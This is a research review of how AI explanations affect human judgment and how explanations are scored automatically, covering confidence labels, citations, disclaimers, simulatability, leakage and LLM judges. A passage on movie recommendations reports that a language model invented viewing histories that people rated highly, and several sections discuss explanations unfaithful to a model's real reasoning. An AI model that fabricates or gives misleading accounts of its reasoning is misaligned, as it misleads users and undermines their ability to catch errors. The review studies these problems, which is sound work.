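Cohen and colleagues also argue that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly, but their own comparisons of groups give no evidence of this. Among the displays that people rated, the most trusted one on each task also had the best accuracy: probabilities on the puzzles and AI explanations on the LSAT questions. Two cases are too few to show that ratings predict performance well.

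### Arguments on both sides

Most explanations argue for a single answer, so a natural remedy is to present the case against that answer too. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested this with 80 crowd workers who judged whether factual claims were true. People worked faster with a language model's one-sided explanation than with passages from a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong.

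The researchers then had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. These contrastive explanations reduced overreliance, but they helped people less on claims where the one-sided explanation would have been right. Overall, people did not do significantly better with contrastive explanations than with the search results.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If half the answers are wrong, the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report imply that people who see arguments for and against an answer would judge slightly more answers correctly than people who see a post-hoc explanation (60% versus 58%). If only a tenth are wrong, they would judge fewer correctly (66% versus 71%), because the arguments against would mostly make them doubt correct answers.

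Two opposing arguments can show a reader where to look for a problem, since at least one must contain a mistake or leave something out. A reader who can't check either can only judge which sounds better. Arguments can sway people even on everyday matters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, and the ratings shifted when people saw an argument for the answer, against it, or both. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether people moved closer to the truth.

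### Confidence labels

Another approach is to label an answer with how likely it is to be right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong plant answer advised watering every day, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

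People saw either no indicator or a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble about confidence, icons for sources, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

People who saw a confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.77 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. It was also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The arbitrary indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers, with no significant interaction.

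The small difference between right and wrong answers is a problem for the simplest version of Fok and Weld's theory. The physics answer included its working, and the wrong version misstated Newton's second law as acceleration equals mass times force. That should be easier to check than a bare drug dose, but people were not detectably better at telling right from wrong in physics than in the other topics. They may not have tried to check the answers, even when checking was easy, because they had no decision to make.

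Warren and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted the answers, and changes of 0.15 on a five-point scale may not affect many decisions. The plain label and the source icons earned slightly more trust than the percentage, but the differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell more sharply when an answer labeled as high-confidence turned out to be wrong. The experiment can't show how people would respond to labels that usually matched the answer's accuracy, because the labels it used carried no information about accuracy.

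In interviews, eight AI users disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One thought a high-confidence label meant the chatbot had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Another said he would use the label to decide how much research to do himself, which is closer to what designers intend.

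A more detailed indicator might show which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that how finely a system breaks down its uncertainty significantly affects how people check its output. An explanation can also give the reason for the uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a method that does this for fact-checking. It might explain, for example, that two pieces of evidence conflict, which gives readers something specific to check. But the paper's human evaluation measured the quality of the explanations, not whether they lead people to reject more wrong answers or only to doubt more answers overall.

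### Sources and evidence

Citations are a more direct way to check an answer, if people open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people asked a commercial chatbot questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but trust was lower among people who checked them. For people who don't open them, citations can therefore work like placebic explanations.

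The experiment measured trust rather than whether people accepted the answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding sources to answers led people to accept fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones, although most people never clicked a link.

People may catch more wrong answers when the evidence is easier to reach. Warren and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people engaged more with evidence when it opened in a dropdown within the answer. The people they interviewed also wanted to see the relevant passage quoted, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page for one sentence. A quotation makes an answer easier to check, as Fok and Weld recommend in their theory. But it omits the rest of the page, so a selective quotation could make a wrong answer more convincing.

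### Warnings and withheld answers

Some designs try to make readers more careful without giving them new information. Bo and colleagues compared three of these in their experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans. All 400 participants gave their own answer first and then saw an explanation from GPT-4o. One group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third group saw an explanation that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which one.

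The table shows how often people answering LSAT questions switched to GPT-4o's answer when it differed from their own. The d′ values are calculated from these rates.

| Added to the explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

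Highlighting, leaving the answer unstated, and adding a disclaimer all reduced how often people followed wrong advice. With the first two, people also followed right advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04).

It would be surprising if a one-sentence boilerplate disclaimer were the best way to help people catch errors, and the evidence for it is thin. The experiment had only two LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues also tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks, and the disclaimer's effect on the LSAT task was the only significant improvement. The disclaimer did not detectably improve the ratio on the bean task. It also added little to the time people spent on the advice, and it probably would have added more if it had made them check more carefully. Even if the effect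 is real, it may fade when people see the same warning under every answer.

The highlighting can mislead people even when it accurately reflects the model's probabilities. GPT-4o generates text piece by piece, and the researchers highlighted in red the pieces to which it had given a probability below about 37%. But a word may get a low probability only because a synonym would fit as well, as with "large" and "big", and a model may give a high probability to every word of a false statement. The researchers told participants that the colors meant uncertainty but not how they had measured it. On the LSAT questions, participants who saw highlighting gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones (p = .03). They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw no highlighting did.

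Leaving out the answer had the clearest drawback on the bean task, where GPT-4o estimated the number of beans in steps and the researchers removed the last calculation. People moved at least partly toward good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and toward bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first estimate. Some apparently decided the calculation wasn't worth doing and kept their own guess. Extra effort helps people catch errors only if it goes into checking, and here much of it went into working out what the advice was.

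### Readers who can check and readers who can't

The effort of checking an explanation also depends on who is reading it. According to TechFeed, the skin-image experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 included 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Everyone saw an AI's diagnosis in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with similar images, with a heat map, or with a language model's explanation.

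Explanations increased the AI's influence on lay people whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by 6.5 points more than the diagnosis alone did, if the figures DHInsights gives are percentage points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations would offset this loss if they raised accuracy by just 0.7 points more than the diagnosis alone when the AI is right. Lay people could therefore become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching errors.

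Lay people's accuracy improved overall with AI help, but the researchers attribute this to deference to the AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, said that wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them, and credited the overall gain to the quality of the AI: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting." Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation is harder to check, so readers have fewer reasons to reject it.

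Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A physician can compare a claim about a mole's border or a rash's color with the image and with cases they have treated. A lay person may not know what an irregular border looks like, and so may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. Zewe also reports that the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most, and these people most need to catch its errors.

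Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses for a skin disease, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They deferred more to wrong advice than the physicians did, which suggests that clinical experience helps beyond what students learn in medical school.

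Physicians could evaluate the explanations, but they were not detectably more accurate with them than with the diagnosis alone. One possible reason is that an expert who can easily judge the image doesn't need help checking the AI's answer. If so, explanations should help most when a reader knows enough to test their claims but finds the problem hard.

Some results with doctors fit this idea. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' accuracy on written cases. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cancerous and harmless cases. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 5 percentage points. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved,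 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Experience also protected physicians less when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI reports that they then deferred to the AI more, especially when its answer came with a written explanation. A physician who has already made a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, but one who reads the explanation first may look for the features it mentions in the image and find them. The researchers suggest asking users for a diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider.

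## How do automated methods score an explanation?

Most of the experiments described so far needed human participants, from crowd workers to dermatologists. Developers can score an explanation without recruiting anyone by comparing it with one a person wrote, changing the model's input and checking whether the explanation still fits the model's behavior, testing what another model can predict from it, or asking another model to rate it. These methods use different information, so a high score means something different for each.

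### Overlap with a reference text

The oldest automated scores count the words an explanation shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. Suppose a teacher's note on the integral is "The simplified curve stays below 0.6, so the area must be less than 1," and a model writes "The simplified curve stays below 0.6, so the area must be more than 1."

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of the model's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also appear in the reference explanation.

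| Length of run | Runs in the model's sentence | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 14 | 13 | 92.9% |
| 2 words | 13 | 11 | 84.6% |
| 3 words | 12 | 9 | 75.0% |
| 4 words | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |

BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, which here is 0.81 out of 1. It also penalizes texts shorter than the reference, but the two texts here are the same length. ROUGE, a score from research on summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both scores here are 13/14, or 0.93.

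So the model's sentence scores very well even though it states the opposite of the teacher's conclusion. A correct paraphrase, "The graph never rises above 0.6, which keeps the total under 1", scores far worse. It shares only "the" (twice), "0.6" and "1" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 4/14, or 0.29. Its BLEU is 0 because no two consecutive words match the reference.

BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use a language model to turn each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. They then match each word to the most similar word in the other text:

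Recall = average similarity of each reference word to its closest match in the explanation

Precision = average similarity of each explanation word to its closest match in the reference

BERTScore (F1) = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This helps the paraphrase, because "graph" can now match "curve". It barely penalizes the reversed fact, because "more" and "less" appear in similar contexts and tend to get similar numbers. If the 13 shared words each matched at 0.98 and "more" matched "less" at 0.85 (invented figures), the score would be 0.97. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight, which could shrink the penalty further because "less" is a common word.

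Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU only mildly penalizes changing "A because B" to "B because A". The change may be tolerable in a rough translation, but in an explanation it reverses cause and effect.

Overlap scores also don't account for the behavior of the model being explained. Hase, Zhang and colleagues describe a case in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) where the correct answer is A but the model chooses B. An explanation that argues for A will get a higher BLEU score than one that argues for B, the model's answer, because the human-written reference explains A.

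These scores can be almost unrelated to quality. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had people grade language models' solutions to 50 statistics questions. BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.08 with people's grades for the explanations, and BERTScore had one of −0.01 (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). Overlap may work better for short texts with few good wordings, but a statistics problem can be explained correctly in many ways.

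### Changing the model's input

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered to the model, researchers can remove those inputs and see whether the output changes. Suppose a classifier gives a hotel review a 0.90 probability of being fake, and the explanation ranks "luxurious", "amazing" and "husband" as the most important words. Researchers delete the words in that order and rerun the classifier after each deletion.

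Suppose a model's predicted probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40 as the three words listed in an explanation are deleted in order. The drops are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, which average 0.42. An explanation that listed the same words in reverse order might produce drops of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, which average 0.25. The first explanation scores higher because it put the most influential word first. This method is called most-relevant-first deletion, and the average drop is a simple version of the area under the curve that researchers usually report. Some researchers plot the remaining probability instead of the drop, so a smaller area is better.

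*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) applied the deletion test to SHAP and LIME, two methods that give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. The test suits these methods because their numbers already rank the inputs. An explanation gets a good score for finding inputs that the model depends on, even if nobody can understand the explanation or the prediction is wrong.

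The test can mislead in two ways. If "luxurious" and "luxury" both appear in the review, deleting one may not change the classifier's output, even though the classifier uses both, because the other carries the same information. Deleting words also produces broken sentences, and the classifier may react to the broken grammar rather than the missing word.

Deletion tests are harder to apply to fluent prose. According to the working for answer B, a symmetry trick removes the eˣ, but researchers can't delete any word in the question to test whether the model used that trick. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues instead inserted words into the input and, when the model's answer changed, checked whether its explanation mentioned them. Young's study of misleading hints used similar logic. A model can pass such a test by mentioning the word without saying that it changed the answer.

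Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or incoherent inputs. Most earlier tests change one concept at a time, so they also miss cases where a model responds to a combination, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain.

A related test measures stability. Researchers change the input slightly, generate a new explanation and compare it with the old one. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the contribution scores, the feature rankings, and the overlap between the top features. For example, if two of the top three features stay the same, the overlap is 0.67.

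It is a bad sign if an explanation changes a lot when the model's behavior has barely changed. But stability alone is easy to achieve. A placebic explanation such as "The model considered all the relevant words" never changes, yet it gives no information about the model.

### Simulated readers

Simulatability is how well a reader of the explanation can predict what the model will do. In the automated version, the reader is another model, called the simulator. The procedure that Mayne and colleagues use has four steps:

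1. The model being explained reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why.
2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two details.
3. The simulator sees the first patient, the model's answer and the second patient, and predicts what the model will say about the second. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.
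4. The model gives its actual answer for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the improvement in the simulator's accuracy, which can also be expressed as a share of the largest possible improvement:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

Normalized gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 points and the normalized gain is 0.30, because 20 points of improvement were possible. A negative gain means the explanations made the simulator's predictions less accurate. The normalized gain becomes unreliable when the simulator is already nearly perfect, since a rise from 98% to 99% gives 0.50.

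The choice of the second input matters a lot. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator has to guess the model's answer because the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so a wrong guess would reveal little about the explanation.

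In some versions, the simulator predicts the model's answer to the same question the explanation is about. An explanation that begins "B is correct because" gives the answer away, so the simulator can score perfectly without learning anything about why the model chose B. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. It can outweigh everything else in the score, but it doesn't mean the explanation is bad. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

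Their solution is to test whether the simulator can identify the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. They calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two groups equal weight:

Leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 28 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 24.2 points, but the adjusted gain is only 9.

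Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of one system's answers when it saw that system's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when it saw people's explanations. After adjustment, people's explanations scored 14.7 points and the system's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crowd workers' ratings were more closely related to whether an explanation gave the answer away than to whether it helped the simulator.

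Mayne and colleagues' procedure avoids this kind of leakage because the simulator sees the model's original answer both times. But a simulator can also ignore the explanation and solve the problem itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. With no explanations and no examples of the model's behavior, a simulator still matched the model's answers more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The model had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always answered correctly would have matched it only 50% of the time. The simulator probably scored higher because many of the same items were difficult for it too.

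Replacing the names of the categories with labels such as "Class_0" can stop a simulator from solving the task directly, but Poché and colleagues showed that it brings leakage back. They created a dummy explanation that only named the category behind each label, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and it beat every real explanation method they compared it with. They recommend always including a dummy like this, testing more of the model's errors, and using several simulators.

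Using several simulators matters because a single one can give the wrong impression. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. Other researchers train the simulator instead of prompting it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one copy of the model's architecture with explanations and another without, then compares how well they predict the original model.

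Researchers also disagree about what the gain measures. Mayne and colleagues treat it as faithfulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to measure usefulness. Both views have some merit, because an explanation can improve predictions of the model only if it contains some information about the model that the reader can use. But an accurate explanation will score zero if the simulator can't follow it, and an unfaithful one can score well if it happens to correlate with the model's behavior.

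The gain also measures only one kind of usefulness. A student could predict that the model will make the same sign error on a similar integral without knowing that it is an error. Simulated readers can do other tasks, though. Lukassen and colleagues had language models estimate how far off an energy forecast was, with and without an explanation. This is closer to the decision a user faces, but the reader is still a machine.

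### LLM judges

An LLM judge can score an explanation without a reference text or access to the model being explained. Its prompt usually contains the explanation, some background, a list of criteria and a scale. It may also assign a persona, such as "You are an end user with no technical background." The judge can rate explanations one at a time or choose the better of two. Comparing pairs can reveal differences too small to change a rating, but the better explanation may still be bad.

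G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used method for getting single ratings, developed for summaries and chatbot replies. The researchers give the judge a task description and a definition of one criterion, such as coherence, and the judge writes its own list of evaluation steps. The researchers then add these steps to the prompt with the text to be rated, and the judge gives a score from 1 to 5.

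Judges tend to give whole numbers and to favor one of them, so many texts end up tied. Liu and colleagues therefore use the probability that the judge gives to each possible score:

Score = Σ (probability of each score × that score)

If the judge gives a probability of 30% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 10% to a 5, the final score is the weighted average, 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers ran it 20 times and used the share of runs that gave each score. Researchers still use this weighting, for example in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which applies it to ratings from 0 to 100.

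The decimal scores look more precise than they are. They reflect how the judge divides its probability between the possible scores, and it can consistently favor the wrong one. On summaries, weighting the scores by probability raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's only from 0.502 to 0.514.

A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee a careful judgment either. Nagarkar and colleagues gave their judges the correct solution to each statistics problem and had them score answers from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. One problem was to find a gambler's chance of turning $50 into $200 before going broke, which is 0.25. One model used the wrong method and got about 0.05. The judge, a small DeepSeek model, gave the solution 3.5 on all three criteria and called it "mostly correct". Stronger judges should do better, because they can often solve the problem themselves.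 If a judge recalculates the integral behind answer B and finds the sign error, its score for correctness reflects more than how the text reads.

Other criteria can't be checked from the text. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. The table paraphrases their questions and adds what it would take to measure each dimension.

| Dimension | What the judge rates | What would measure it |
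|---|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive the explanation is | Ratings from the intended readers |
| Clarity | How clearly it is presented | Ratings from the intended readers |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | A test of readers' comprehension |
| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to understand or judge the prediction | How accurately readers judge predictions with it |
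| Actionability | How much it would help someone take the right next step | Readers' decisions with and without it |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps someone trust the model neither too much nor too little | Readers' trust across many right and wrong predictions |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | A comparison with what the model computes |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | Tests on the model, such as deletion |

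In one prompt, a model predicts with a probability of 0.904 that a telephone customer will stay. The explanation lists changes that would reverse the prediction, such as canceling the phone service and raising total charges from about 221 to about 8,462. Anyone with access to the model could enter these changes and see whether the prediction flips, but the judge can't. It is given only five of the customer's 45 features, the type of model and the name of the explanation method, and has to assess how faithful the explanation seems.

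The automated judge's faithfulness ratings depended mostly on which method had produced the explanation, so the judge may be rating the method's reputation. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings had almost no relation to the deletion scores (a rank correlation of −0.13). Deletion is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, but it gives no reason to treat them as measurements.

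Rating trust calibration is even harder, because the judge's input contains only one prediction and doesn't include whether the customer stayed. The judge also has no trust of its own to adjust, so it can only estimate how the explanation would affect someone else's. The end-user persona specifies whose reaction to estimate, but doesn't remove the judge's technical knowledge.

The judge also gives all eight ratings in a single reply, so its earlier scores may influence the later ones, even though the prompt asks it to rate each dimension independently. A clear explanation might get a higher faithfulness score just because it is clear. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe the ratings as perceived quality and don't present them as a replacement for human studies. But someone who sees only a score labeled "faithfulness" may take it for a test of the model.

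| Method | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference | Weak evidence: rewards similarity to what a person wrote | None | None |
| Deletion | None | Direct evidence, but only about the inputs the explanation names | None |
| Stability | None | Weak evidence: an empty explanation can be stable | None |
| Simulated readers | None | Indirect evidence, if the simulator isn't solving the task itself or exploiting leaked answers | Evidence for the task tested, if people would use the explanation as the simulator does |
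| LLM judges | An estimate of how convincing readers would find it | An impression only | An impression only, though a capable judge can check whether the answer is right |

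## How closely do automated scores match human ratings?

Before relying on an LLM judge, researchers usually have people rate some of the same explanations and check whether the two sets of scores agree. Agreement can mean ranking the explanations in the same order or giving them the same scores, and a judge that ranks them exactly as people do may still give every one a different score.

### Same order, different scores

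Suppose people and a judge rate four explanations from 1 to 5, and the judge scores each one a point higher than people do.

| Explanation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 2 |
| X | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 5 |

Two common statistics compare only the order. Both run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders):

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

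Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Here n is the number of explanations. Both statistics equal 1 in this example. If the judge had swapped its scores for Y and Z, one of the six pairs would be in the wrong order, so τ would be 0.67 and ρ would be 0.80. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than ρ, so a τ of 0.5 in one study may mean closer agreement than a ρ of 0.6 in another.

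Mean absolute error is the average gap between the two scores, regardless of which is higher, and here it is 1 point. That gap makes no difference if a developer only wants the best explanation, since people and the judge would both pick Z. But if the developer shows users every explanation that scores at least 4, the judge would pass both Y and Z, while people would pass only Z.

Raters can also agree by luck, and chance-corrected statistics allow for this. For pass-or-fail decisions, the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

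κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With a pass mark of 4, people and the judge agree on three of the four explanations, or 75%. People pass 25% and the judge passes 50%, so by chance they would agree 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for numerical ratings and any number of raters:

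α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference. In the example, it is 1 within each explanation and 3.43 between two ratings drawn at random from all eight, so α is 0.71. If people had instead given 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge 4, 4, 4 and 5, the order would still match perfectly and the error would still be 1 point, but α would be 0, because the same one-point gap lowers α more when the explanations' ratings hardly differ.

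### How closely people agree with one another

People also disagree about explanations, which limits how well any judge can match them. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* by asking trained evaluators to rate one-sentence interpretations of interview remarks. A single evaluator's ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, so about half of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the texts and the rest came from the evaluators.

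Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks:

Reliability of an average of k people = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of one evaluator's ratings. For three evaluators, the formula gives 0.74 to 0.78, as Han and colleagues report. A judge's correlation with human ratings can be expected to reach at most the square root of those ratings' reliability. A judge whose scores matched the evaluators' shared view exactly would therefore correlate at about 0.70 to 0.74 with one evaluator and 0.86 to 0.88 with the average of three.

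A judge can therefore agree with the average human rating more closely than two people agree with each other, without being a better rater than a person. An additional person's ratings would also match the average more closely than they would match another individual's.

### From word overlap to LLM judges

In 2021, Miruna Clinciu, Arash Eshghi and Helen Hastie asked which automated scores track people's ratings of explanations. They collected written explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events make others more or less likely, and had people rate how clear and informative each one was. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE tracked these ratings weakly. BERTScore and BLEURT, which both use language models, tracked them more closely.

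On the statistics problems that Nagarkar and colleagues used, neither BLEU nor BERTScore tracked people's grades for explanation, but LLM judges did better. Three small judges, each given the correct solution, reached a Kendall's τ of 0.21 (DeepSeek), 0.46 (Mistral) and 0.52 (LLaMA) against those grades.

Unlike the judge in the worked example, the DeepSeek judge showed no detectable tendency to score explanations higher or lower than people did (p = .58), but it was the worst of the three at ranking them as people did. LLaMA was the best at ranking them, although its scores differed systematically from people's (p = .003). People had given DeepSeek's own solutions the highest grades, so its skill at solving problems did not make it a good judge.

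A judge's agreement with people also depended on which model's work it was grading. The Mistral judge's τ for explanations was 0.64 on its own solutions and 0.22 on those of the original LLaMA model. Researchers who validate a judge on one model's explanations can't assume it will do as well on another's.

### What a correlation of 0.69 measures

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report a "strong positive association" between the ratings of their judge, GPT-5.4, and those of people (Spearman's ρ = .693, p < .001). The 48 people, recruited online, rated six explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. The correlation is based on 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each of the four text-only explanations on each of eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability.

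Those 32 pairs mix two kinds of agreement. Human ratings and the judge's scores may both be higher for clarity than for actionability, or they may both rank the same explanation as clearest. Only the second kind helps a developer choose between explanations, and the correlation could be high without it. For example, if both sets of scores put the eight qualities in the same order, with no overlap between the scores for different qualities, Spearman's ρ over the 32 pairs would be 0.97 even if the judge ranked the four explanations in the reverse of the human order on every quality.

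In the judge's much larger set of text-only ratings, average scores differed widely between qualities, with clarity at 5.70 out of 7 and actionability at 2.89. If people's scores differed in a similar way, that difference alone could account for much of the .693.

Separate correlations for each quality would answer the developer's question, but each is based on only four explanations. They range from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability, with trust calibration at 0.20. Four explanations can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match on any one quality would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory and warn that the overall agreement may not extend to every quality.

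The judge's scores also differed from people's, with a mean absolute error of 0.87 points on the seven-point scale. The judge's average score was only 0.26 points higher than people's, so most of the error did not come from general leniency, and subtracting a constant from every score would not remove it.

The judge's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME had almost no correlation with the deletion test (ρ = −.127). They correlated strongly with rank stability (ρ = .749), which is how similarly an explanation ranks the inputs after a small change to the data.

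The strong correlation may come entirely from the difference between the two methods. The judge rated SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP was also generally more stable. If there were equal numbers of SHAP and LIME explanations, every SHAP explanation ranked above every LIME explanation on both measures, and the two measures were unrelated within each method, ρ would be 0.75. The correlation therefore gives little reason to think the judge could tell a stable SHAP explanation from an unstable one.

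### Movie recommendations

In a larger study, *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 14 models and 216 people rated explanations of movie recommendations. A language model wrote the explanations from 18 prompts. Some prompts included the path the recommender had followed, for example from a movie the viewer had watched, through its genre, to the recommended movie. Others included the viewer's history instead, or no information about the viewer. The models rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness. People rated 100 of the explanations, and about 17 people rated each one.

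Among the automated judges, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most closely with human ratings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.41 and an α of 0.45. Its ranking was moderately similar to people's, but its scores were not close enough to replace theirs, since Wardatzky and colleagues treat 0.67 as the lowest α that supports even tentative conclusions.

People agreed with one another even less, with an α of 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the prompt. No judge could reach 0.45 against individual ratings this inconsistent, so the comparison with Grok almost certainly used average ratings. By the formula above, the average rating from 17 such people would have a reliability of roughly 0.44 to 0.68. Some of the gap between Grok and people therefore comes from noise in the human ratings, which a better judge could not remove.

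The table shows the average ratings for the five prompts that people saw.

| Information and instructions in the prompt | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| No viewer information; write for a layperson and make the system transparent | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Viewing history; write for a layperson and make the system transparent | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Viewing history; write for a layperson | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
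| The recommender's actual path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The automated and human averages differ by only 0.15 points across the five prompts, but both rank correlations are just 0.4 because the automated judges ranked first the prompt that people ranked fourth. People's average ratings for their top four prompts are so close that the order may be due to chance. The judges and people agree most clearly that the last prompt produced the worst explanations.

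That prompt was also the only one of the five that included the real reason for the recommendation. When the model had no information about the viewer, it invented a viewing history or a favorite genre, and people rated those explanations highest. Neither people nor judges reliably penalized false content. People might more easily notice made-up claims about their own tastes, but they were rating recommendations made for someone else.

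The true explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words on average, so their low ratings may reflect their length. Word count correlated with people's ratings at 0.46 and with the judges' at 0.51. If length were the only influence they shared, the two sets of ratings would still correlate at about 0.46 × 0.51 = 0.23. Some of the agreement between people and judges may therefore come from a shared preference for longer text.

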